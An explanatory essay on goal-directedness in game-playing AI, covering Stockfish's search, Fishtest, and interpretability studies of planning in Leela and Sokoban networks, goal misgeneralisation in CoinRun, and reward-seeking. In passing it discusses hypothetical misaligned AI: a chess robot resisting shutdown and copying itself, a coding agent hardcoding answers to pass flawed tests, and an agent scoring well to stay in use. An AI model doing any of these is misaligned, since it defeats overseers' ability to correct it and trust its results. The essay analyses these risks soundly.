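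To get from scores to a move, the engine uses a rule called minimax:

- where the search stops, value = the network's score
- with White to move, value = the highest value White can reach in one move
- with Black to move, value = the lowest value Black can reach in one move

So each side picks its best move on the assumption that the other side will do the same. Suppose Stockfish has White and is choosing between sending a knight toward Black's king and offering to exchange queens. Black has two replies to each move, and the search stops there. (The numbers are invented.)

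| White's move | Black's reply | Score | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight attack | Rook defends the king | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Knight attack | Pawn advances in the centre | +0.9 | |
| Queen exchange | King recaptures | +0.2 | at most +0.2 |
| Queen exchange | Bishop recaptures | not needed | |

The attack is worth +0.6, because Black would answer it with the rook, which holds White to 0.6 rather than 0.9. The engine then looks at the exchange and finds a reply that holds White to +0.2. It can stop there without scoring the bishop's recapture, because Black would avoid the recapture if it scored higher than +0.2, and a lower score would only make the exchange look worse. Skipping positions in this way is called alpha-beta pruning. An explanation on the chess site Lichess describes the general principle as not evaluating anything that can't affect the final result.

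Stockfish plays the knight attack, expecting the rook move. If Black did move the rook, the next search would bring the queen into the attack. But Black pushes the centre pawn instead. Stockfish now searches from the new position:

| White's move | Black's reply | Score | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen joins the attack | Pawn advances again and wins a piece | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Queen joins the attack | Knight retreats | +2.0 | |
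| White captures the pawn | Black recaptures | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| White captures the pawn | Black castles | +0.8 | |

Bringing up the queen would now lose a piece, so the engine drops the attack and captures the pawn. Black's unexpected move is better than the first search indicated, because that search stopped just short of the moves that make it strong. White's plan has changed completely, but in both searches the engine chose the move that guaranteed the highest value whatever Black replied.

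A real search is far larger. With 30 legal moves in each position, following every line for eight half-moves leads to 30^8, or about 656 billion, final positions. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, so searching them all would take up to 22 minutes. Searching two half-moves deeper would take nearly two weeks.

Alpha-beta pruning helps a lot, but Stockfish also takes shortcuts that could change the answer. It discards moves that merely look unpromising, searches others only shallowly, and searches forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply. It searches to a depth of one half-move, then two, then three, and returns to discarded moves as the depth grows. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, describes an extra search at the end of each line that continues until no winning tactical moves are left, because a score taken halfway through an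 exchange of pieces would be misleading.

With all these shortcuts, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per position at high depths. Since 1.5^50 is about 640 million, it could reach a nominal depth of 50 half-moves by searching roughly that many positions. According to the FAQ, the shortcuts mean that Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

### What keeps it playing to win

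The opponent's moves change the position Stockfish searches, but not the rule it uses to choose a move. Stockfish never plays a weaker move out of pity or fairness, because its scores contain only an estimate of the result. It applies the same rule in lost positions. If every line scores below zero, it takes the one closest to zero, and a person watching would say that it had started to play for a draw.

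Stockfish is flexible because it searches again at every turn. It stores results from earlier searches to save time, but it isn't committed to last turn's plan, so it has no reluctance to overcome when the plan fails. A human player who has spent twenty minutes preparing an attack may find it painful to abandon.

The engine's foresight comes from taking the lowest value on Black's turn. In the example, it rejected the queen's attack before Black could refute it. MIRI also credits Stockfish with "brilliant feints", but minimax does not raise a move's value for the chance that the opponent will fall into a trap. A human facing a beginner might have tried the queen's attack, which would have led to +2.0 if Black had retreated, but the search counted only the −1.5 from Black's best reply. A Stockfish move may look like a feint, but the engine chose it for its value against the best reply it found.

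None of these steps involves an emotion. People can't read the numbers in the evaluation network as they can the rest of the code, but the network returns a score for a position in less than a microsecond, and the search compares these scores. Even if some kind of experience accompanied these steps, people could explain why the engine captured the pawn without knowing about that experience.

### Kasparov's mistake

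People used to expect that a machine without passion would play chess without imagination. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how this expectation misled Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. When an interviewer asked him in 1989 whether a computer would one day be champion, he called the idea ridiculous. He said that a machine would always be a tool for practice and that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which he said included intuition and imagination.

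In February 1996 Kasparov played a match against an early version of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. In the first game the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it, and he saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back. He later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He would have considered such a sacrifice himself, because it broke up Black's pawns and exposed the king a little, but he had thought that computers couldn't see the long-term effects of such changes. He lost that game but won the match, then lost the rematch in 1997.

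Deep Blue used almost all its computing power to look ahead, and it scored positions by a method that Yudkowsky and Soares describe as fairly simple. It had no neural network that had learned to judge pawn structure. But if loose pawns tend to lead to a loss of material ten moves later, a deep enough search will find that loss. Deep Blue could therefore choose the same move as Kasparov without his reason for it. It found the sacrifice through the same search that found dull recaptures, since it did not sort moves into logical and creative ones.

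Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov was picturing a human player with some parts missing. A promising young player who lost all enjoyment of chess and all ambition would probably get worse, because those feelings keep a person studying and concentrating, but Deep Blue never relied on them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Kasparov's mistake to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it contains no blood. They are sure that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, since its engineers understood every part of the code.

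Kasparov explained his victory in 1996 by saying that he had avoided giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate toward, and that without one it drifted "planlessly". He was partly right, because minimax does have this weakness. If nothing within reach of the search changes the score, choosing the highest value doesn't favour any move. Stockfish's deeper search and better evaluation have made such positions rarer, but its developers were still working on the problem in 2026. They reported that version 18 was much better than earlier ones at judging fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely despite having fewer pieces. An engine that misjudges a fortress may keep preferring a line that makes no progress, because it chooses moves by its estimate of how close it is to winning.

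### What people wrote and what training supplied

According to the argument about long tasks, training for success favours systems that keep returning to a target. Stockfish is not strong evidence for this because its target did not come from training. People wrote the move generator, the search and the rule that takes the highest value on the engine's own turn.

The evaluation does come from training, though older versions used handwritten rules about matters such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The Stockfish team introduced a neural network in version 12 and, according to the Stockfish announcement of version 16.1, later removed the handwritten rules altogether. For version 19 the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The network learns to estimate how good a position is. It doesn't choose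 moves, and by itself it does nothing to bring about a high score or avoid a low one.

The minimax rule sets Stockfish's target. If someone swapped "highest" and "lowest" in that rule and left the network alone, the engine would steer toward its own defeat. It would probably do this badly, because the network learned from ordinary chess, but it would pursue defeat as persistently as it now pursues a win.

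Another process in Stockfish's development does resemble training for success. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, anyone with an idea for improving the engine submits it to a testing system called Fishtest. Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one and send in the results. New networks go through the same tests, first in short games and then in longer ones, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*.

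Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how the server decides when to stop. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds a certain small amount of strength, and keeps a running total of

log(probability of the results if the change helps / probability of the results if it does nothing)

In a typical test, the change passes if the total reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, a change passes when the results so far are about 19 times as probable if it helps as if it doesn't.

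Most improvements are tiny, so detecting them takes many games. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records one accepted change, in which a contributor adjusted some of the engine's numerical settings for very long games. In the first test, the new version won 20,207 games, lost 19,894 and drew 38,071, a surplus of 313 wins in more than 78,000 games. A second test gave a surplus of 302 wins in 44,360 games. The change seemed to make the engine slightly weaker in short games, with 14,169 wins and 14,409 losses, but the developers kept it for its benefit in long games.

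Fishtest can also tune such settings automatically. It shifts many of them slightly at once, plays games with the changed settings, and moves them in the direction that does better. This is very similar to the training update described earlier, except that it adjusts a few hundred details of how to search instead of persistence.

Selection for winning does act on Stockfish, and it must help preserve the engine's persistence. If a contributor proposed a change that made the engine stop pursuing the win whenever it was a pawn ahead, the engine would lose games and the change would fail the test. But Fishtest started with a program that already looked for the highest value, so it has made the engine better at finding that value without having to supply the objective.

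### The queen that came out early

People can see a goal in a chess program even when no line of its code states that goal. In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This fitted Dennett's rule that attributing a goal should help predict behaviour, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program represented many other things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the way its processes worked together.

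The pattern in the program's play was real, and anyone who knew of it could predict moves that they couldn't practically have worked out from the code. An opponent who decided that the program had no such tendency because no line of code stated it would have missed the chance to chase its queen. So a system can have a stable tendency even if nobody wrote it down as a goal. This matters for neural networks because people write hardly any of what determines their behaviour.

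Stockfish must have many tendencies like this. Players who study its games describe it as fighting for open lines or weakening the pawns around a king, though the search contains no instruction to do either. These intermediate aims come from the search that programmers wrote and the scores learned in training, so training contributes to what Stockfish pursues from move to move. But the engine drops any of these aims as soon as another line of play scores higher. And the tendency in Dennett's example served the program poorly, since it helped opponents to win.

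Stockfish is therefore fairly strong evidence for one part of the long-task argument. A chess game has many dependent steps and an opponent who deliberately creates obstacles. Stockfish succeeds by finding new ways to reach the same target, and this can be explained without feelings. It is weak evidence at best that training would give a system a target nobody had written. Neural networks that play chess well without any hand-written search are a better test of that.

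### Do chess programs have goals at all?

Some people deny that Stockfish pursues a goal at all. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post responding to MIRI's essay, argues that a program trying to win would do many things that chess programs never do. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the program doesn't claim the game or start cheating too. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or lure weak ones into mistakes, and it never looks for extra games to win. Other critics add that the engine doesn't resist when someone overturns the board or refuses to carry out its moves.

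According to the post, a chess program does optimise winning, or some proxy for it, when choosing among legal moves. But many different goals would produce the same moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" outside the game. Training on chess doesn't favour those few, and in fact works against them, because any part of the network that dealt with the world outside the board would be unavailable for chess.

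Two of the post's supporting points are weaker. The first is that a chess program receives no reward for winning once training is over, but Stockfish searches for the highest value whether or not anyone is still adjusting it. The second is that the program doesn't know that successive boards belong to the same game, but Stockfish has to keep track of earlier positions because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times.

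A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that the critic was reading too much into the example. It was meant to counter two common claims, that AI will never beat people at intellectual tasks and that it will never pursue a goal reliably over a long period. Stockfish is a counterexample to both. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess program would become dangerous if developers optimised it enough. On this view, chess programs do pursue goals, and they are safe because they can do so little. A move consists of a piece and a destination square, so people could list every possible output in advance and check that none is harmful. Nobody could do that for a system that can write any text or run any program.

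The possible outputs would be easy to list. There are 64 × 63, or 4,032, ways to choose a starting square and a different destination, plus a few extra outputs for pawns that turn into other pieces.

The critic accepted the distinction between narrow and general systems but thought the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess could output anything, yet the critic expected it to become good at chess without acquiring a desire to win that showed up outside chess. The critic also complained that MIRI's essay uses the word "goal" about 80 times without defining it. That isn't quite fair, because MIRI does define goal-oriented behaviour, as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. But this definition leaves open how much of the world a system has to be able to deal with, which is what the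 two sides disagree about.

If wanting in the behavioural sense is a matter of degree, both descriptions can be right. Stockfish deals with an enormous variety of obstacles, but only on the board. The description "it is trying to win" predicts its moves very well, but also wrongly implies that it would object if someone knocked the pieces over. "It is trying to reach a won position by legal moves" predicts the moves without that false implication, so it describes the engine's target better. The critic is right that someone who knew only this description couldn't say what the engine would do with wider powers.

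The limits on what Stockfish can represent protect people as much as its small number of outputs does. If someone connected it to a robot arm strong enough to hold an opponent in the chair, Stockfish still wouldn't use the arm for that, because its search doesn't include holding the opponent as a move and its network has no way to score the result.

Besides making moves, a chess program uses its computer's memory. One could imagine a program that learned to control its own search and came to search very broadly early in the game because doing so won more often. This might work because the broad search filled the memory, which made the operating system shut down other programs and left more room for the search. Training would then strengthen a habit that harmed the other programs, even though the chess program had no representation of them. But if an engineer protected the other programs'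 memory, the chess program would have no other way to get rid of them, so it would lack the second mark of wanting them gone.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a much bolder claim about chess in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described a chess-playing robot whose builders think they can simply turn it off if something goes wrong. He argued that unless they design it very carefully, it will resist them, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody programmed it to do so. His reason, which MIRI later gave about shutdown, was that a destroyed robot can't play chess.

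Stockfish does nothing of the kind. Version 19 even ends its own process in some circumstances. If the software around it sends an impossible position, the engine prints a critical error, states the reason and shuts down. (Earlier versions assumed that every position they received was legal, and could crash if one wasn't.)

For Omohundro's prediction to apply, Stockfish would need several things it lacks. Its input would have to include the off switch and the person reaching for it, and it would need actions that could affect them, such as sending messages or copying files. It would also have to predict the results of those actions. The rules of chess determine exactly what position follows each move, but no such rules exist for people and computers, so it would have to learn a model of them. Finally, its scores would have to cover being switched off. At present it scores only chess positions,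 and a game that simply stops has no score. An early shutdown would lower its score if its objective were to "win as many games as possible this year" rather than to "choose the best move in this position".

With these additions, the minimax rule would hardly have to change. The engine would compare a line in which the operator switches it off with one in which it prevents this, and would choose whichever had the higher value. To that extent Omohundro's reasoning is sound, but his example doesn't explain how a chess program would acquire the additions. Getting better at chess doesn't produce them, because a version of Stockfish that spent part of its time modelling the room would have less time to analyse the board, and would probably lose on Fishtest to the version that didn't.

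## Neural networks trained to win games: learned planning and learned targets

Stockfish looks ahead because programmers wrote a search for it, and it plays for a win because they wrote a rule that picks the move with the highest value. A neural network that plays a game on its own has neither written into it. If it plays well, it may have learned to plan, which means predicting the consequences of several actions and comparing them. Or it may have learned a huge number of rules about what good moves look like. Since 2019 researchers have looked for planning in a few such networks, first in their behaviour and later in their internal workings. Other experiments have tested what trained networks steer toward, which isn't always what their developers rewarded.

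### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose scores helped to train Stockfish 19, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network can also play without the search, by processing each position once and giving every legal move a probability. It reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess this way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network alone has learned to look ahead.

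In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes the knight, White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. The immediate effect of the first move is just to lose a knight. The network plays it anyway, and the question is whether anything inside the network represents the rook arriving on h4.

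Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. This made it less likely that simple rules explained the successes. But their results come only from hard positions the network got right, so they are weak evidence about ordinary play.

Their first method was probing. The network works through a position in 15 layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every square of the board. A probe is a small separate formula that researchers train to read something off those numbers. This one had to say where the third move would land:

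probability that the third move lands on square s ∝ exp( (U × a_s) · (V × a_1) )

Here a_s is the network's list of numbers for square s, a_1 is its list for the square where the first move lands, and U and V are tables of numbers that the researchers adjust until the probe predicts well. At the layer where it worked best, the probe predicted the right square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network filled with random numbers was right in 15%, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

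A probe can show that a network contains information about a future move, but not that this information affects what it plays, so Jenner and colleagues also intervened. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, perhaps with one piece added, and copied its activity at a single square from the altered board into the original run. If activity at h4 represents the coming checkmate, replacing it should make the network less likely to choose the knight move, even though the knight never goes near h4.

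Replacing the activity at the third move's square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. Among the 61 squares unconnected with the first move, the third move or the alteration, even the most influential in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

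They also found part of the route the information takes. One component in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and a single number sets the strength of that link. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, but setting just this one to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Switching off the component's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

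This is good evidence that the network uses information about a move two turns ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found signs of the fifth move and faint signs of the seventh, which seems to be about the limit. Planning also involves comparing alternatives, but Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz then selected about 600 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favour either of two first moves. Disturbing the activity at the third move's square on one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network compares the two continuations.

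Cruz doesn't claim to have settled whether this is planning or very sophisticated pattern matching. The component that carries information back from the third move responds to certain arrangements of squares, and responds in much the same way when they come two or four moves later. A general look-ahead procedure would behave like that, but so would a pattern general enough to apply at any point in a line of play.

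Leela's training also limits what the result can show. Nobody built look-ahead into the version that Jenner and colleagues examined, but it learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela had run. Those searches looked ahead, and the network learned to produce something close to their answers without searching.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would have played if its calculation had stopped at any given layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the final one. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles led to checkmate.

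Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved, and interfering with the third move's square still made the correct first move less likely. But 87% of these solutions involved giving up material, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead of the correct one. The last layers seemed to shift the network towards safer moves. To test this, they pushed the network's activity in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

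The network has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher for the correct move than for the move the network actually chose. Stockfish can't be divided in this way, because its rule is to play whatever scores highest. In Leela's network, training shaped the estimate and the choice of move separately, and nothing forces them to agree. (The full engine does recover the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time to search.)

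Caution usually goes along with winning, so favouring it would have given the network good results in most training games. Sandmann and colleagues checked that the training procedure would have put about 93% of its weight on the correct moves in these puzzles, so such positions had probably never come up in training. Caution looks like a mild case of a proxy, something that accompanied success during training and that the system pursues instead of success. "Pursues" may be too strong, since nobody has shown that the network finds varied ways to keep its king safe. It may only have a bias toward quiet moves.

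### Planning learned from reward

Sokoban is a better test of whether reward alone can produce planning. The player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a marked square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for pushing a box onto a marked square, minus 1 for pushing one off, and minus 0.01 for every step. "Model-free" means the training program used only these rewards. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a procedure for searching it, though its design let it run the same calculation several times before each move.

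After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels at the easiest difficulty. Three designs with built-in planning solved 56%, 57% and 84% in the same tests. Guez and colleagues had trained the network on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they gave it seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it wait for up to ten turns before its first move, which shouldn't help a network that relies only on fixed reactions.

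Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, much as we judge wanting in the behavioural sense. That left open whether the network worked out a plan or had learned something else that gave the same results. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. For each square of the grid, they trained one probe to read off which way a box would next be pushed from that square, if at all, and another for the direction from which the player would next step onto that square.

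Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. Bush and colleagues saw the routes grow from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. In some levels the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers held the player still for five turns, the routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. The plans became readable at about the same stage of training as the network began to benefit from extra time.

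To test whether the plans affected the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activity to mark the short route as one that would never be used, and added a push toward the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

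| Where they altered the plan | Player's path: learned change | Player's path: random change | Box's path: learned change | Box's path: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Layer 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Layer 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Bush and colleagues stopped pushing the network toward the long route once the player or the box had set off along it, so the network had to work out the rest of the way itself. It behaved like the driver who knows the street map and can find another way when a road is closed. They also give examples in which the network still formed plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which hadn't happened in training.

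Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another Sokoban network and identified much of its planning mechanism. Some groups of numbers inside the network, with one number for each square, represent "a box here will go right" or "a box here will go down". Learned connections extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and cancels its last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two routes are open, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

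When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these groups had stored from earlier turns, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 groups that didn't represent routes lowered it by 10.5%. They found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues also show why findings from probes need care. Earlier probes for this design relied partly on groups of numbers that only correlated with the plan. Attempts to redirect the player's own movement through those probes succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% when Taufeeque's team changed the route numbers directly. For box movements, the rates were close, at 83% and 86%.

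Training that scored only results produced a network that plans a route, drops it when it fails and finds another. This gives some direct support to the fifth step of the long-task argument, that training for success favours systems that keep returning to a target. But a Sokoban player sees the whole grid and every push has a fixed result, so the only surprises come from the network's own mistakes. The desalination project would keep producing surprises that no one could have predicted from the initial plans. Bush and colleagues say it remains open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

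### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. The program can generate as many levels as needed, and the coin is the only source of reward.

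Langosco, Koch and colleagues noticed that this reward fits more than one target. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they trained agents on levels where the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end, then put it in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they would miss the coin and carry on to the end of the level. In a similar maze experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

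Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent's skills from training still work in new situations, but the agent uses them to pursue a target other than the one its developers rewarded. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed for a more ordinary reason, a lack of skill.

The failure rate is hard to interpret because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a replication in which the agent trained with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, a failure rate of about 41%. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The difference of less than four percentage points may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran straight past coins it could have taken.

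Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin less often than their baseline did, so the agent may have had a slight tendency to move toward coins as well as a strong one to head for the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. The more levels they varied, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

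These researchers could judge the agent's target only from its behaviour. By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues could look inside their Sokoban network and examine a similar difference between the reward and what the network had learned. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a faithful internal measure of value would rate long routes lower than short ones, but the numbers the network uses to represent routes do not reflect length. The network usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless, but it shows that training can produce the right choice in nearly every case without producing an internal measure of value that matches the reward.

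### Several targets, one training record

A training program uses a record of situations, actions and scores. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the goals "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" lead to the same actions and scores, so the record provides no basis for favouring one over another.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to go for the coin or run for the end, and that collecting the coin earns a reward of 1. If the coin is always at the end, both policies earn the same reward. Under the update rule from the long-task argument, a reward difference of zero gives an update of zero, however long the training lasts.

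Now suppose that the developers move the coin in 2% of the training levels, and that an agent running for the end picks it up by luck in half of those levels. Going for the coin then earns 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, more on average. With the same exaggerated step size of 10, one update raises the probability of going for the coin from 50% to only 50.6%. But each further update raises it more, to about 87% after a hundred updates and about 99% after a thousand. Varying a small share of the levels can therefore have a large effect over a long training run.

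A real network doesn't start with two finished policies to choose between. It has to develop each one, and running to the right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin and finding a way to it. An agent that learns to run right first will already be earning nearly all the available reward, and then has little reason to change. (Human evolution offers a larger example of selection producing wants that only went along with success.)

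Developers can also only vary the features they think of. Moving the coin separates it from the wall, but every coin still looks the same. If a coin of another colour later appeared in the level, the agent's training record would not determine whether it counted as a target.

### Is reward itself the target?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. The training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot is putting the rubbish in, its network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens computations about those things. The network doesn't need to represent the button. Turner therefore expected that trained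 agents generally would not come to value reward for its own sake.

CoinRun fits his account. The coin was still the only thing in the level worth points, so an agent that sought reward would have gone to it. But this agent had no way to seek reward, because it received a picture of the level and chose moves, while the score went to the training program. A system that can read about how developers train AI, and perhaps work out how they are scoring it, could represent reward as a goal.

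The usual reply to Turner is that reward is one of the targets consistent with the agent's training record. An agent that sought reward would do whatever earned the most reward, so it would score at least as well as an equally skilled agent with any other target. Varying the levels wouldn't rule out reward as the target. Moving the coin away from the wall separates those two targets, but the reward moves with the coin. If some levels offered points without a coin, an agent seeking reward would collect those too, and the training updates would favour it. This fits Christiano's suggestion that varied training tends to produce agents that want reward.

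The two positions are largely compatible. Turner is right that training doesn't automatically make reward the system's goal. The reply shows only that if a computation aimed at reward arises, training won't remove it for scoring badly. Whether one arises depends on what the system can represent and what it has already learned.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, combined these points in their behavioural selection model of December 2025. They treat a system's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns of computation. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to select it, and loses influence otherwise. Predicting a system's goals therefore requires asking which goals would lead to behaviour that gets selected. It also requires asking which patterns are likely to arise in training, because selection doesn't favour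 any one of several goals that do equally well.

One of their examples is a coding agent whose reward depends on whether its code passes a set of tests. The agent might aim to write the program the user asked for, make the tests pass, or get a high score. It might even have a goal that it means to pursue after training, and score well because that keeps it in use. As long as only good code passes, all of these aims earn the same reward, just as aiming for the coin and aiming for the wall did.

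But suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent can't solve 5 tasks out of 100 honestly, but a flaw in the tests lets it pass them with a trick, such as writing in the expected answers. An agent that aims to pass the tests gets rewards on those tasks that an agent aiming at what the user wanted would miss. Its average reward is 0.05 higher, a difference five times as large as in the example of the moved coin, and this time training pushes the agent away from what the developers wanted. Variety in training corrects the target only if doing what the developers intended raises the score.

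### Skill at planning and a wrong target

None of these experiments shows a network planning carefully toward a seriously wrong target. The Leela and Sokoban networks look ahead, but their targets are close to what their developers rewarded, except that Leela is too cautious and the Sokoban network doesn't favour shorter routes. The CoinRun agent clearly missed what its developers rewarded, but none of the tests on it checked for planning. Since the same kind of training produced both planning and a wrong target in separate networks, it may well be able to produce both in one. But these are small networks in closed games. The Leela network has about 109 million adjustable numbers and looks at most a few moves ahead.

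The CoinRun agent may not have had a target. It showed what look like both marks of wanting when it reached the end of levels it had never seen, past obstacles in new arrangements, but it could have done so by following a rule such as "keep going right, and jump when something is in the way". The end always lay to the right, so in every level an agent following that rule would have behaved just like one trying to reach the end. Researchers could test for the difference by moving the end of the level, or making it worthless to reach, and seeing whether the agent still ran to the right.

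## Wasps and rats: telling a goal from a habit

Biologists and psychologists have tested animals this way for well over a century. They put an animal in a situation where it would act differently if it were pursuing an outcome than if it were following a routine, then watch what it does. None of these tests requires knowing what the animal feels.

### The wasp and the cricket

In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported a famous experiment on the Sphex, a kind of digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone for a moment, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. While one wasp was down her burrow, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again, so he moved it again. He did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight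 in. Every other wasp he tried in that colony behaved the same way.

The forty repetitions suggest that the wasp was running through a fixed series of steps. If nobody interferes, those steps get the cricket underground, so an onlooker could easily suppose that she was working toward that end.

But Fabre then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, the wasp seized it by the antennae and dragged it straight down. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in another place, the wasps were fooled every time. Fabre, who rejected evolution and thought instincts were fixed, treated the flexible wasps as exceptions without explaining why.

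*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how later retellings left out the wasps that behaved flexibly. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, repeated the experiment with a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. On each of three days, she gave up the extra visits after four to seven rounds. A popular biology book of 1931 described Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who listed that book among his references, retold only the forty repetitions and left out Fabre's name. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Many philosophers and computer scientists learned the story from them as a fact about all Sphex wasps.

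Later experiments also gave mixed results. In a five-year study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to 15 different places in random order. Twelve wasps made the extra visit all 15 times, and ten broke the pattern by pulling the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

It's also unclear what the repetition means. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, found that some of them use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp has to learn another way of turning. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position stopped it from jamming in the tunnel. If so, a wasp that repeats the visit may be taking a sensible precaution each time, and the repetition wouldn't show that it lacks a goal.

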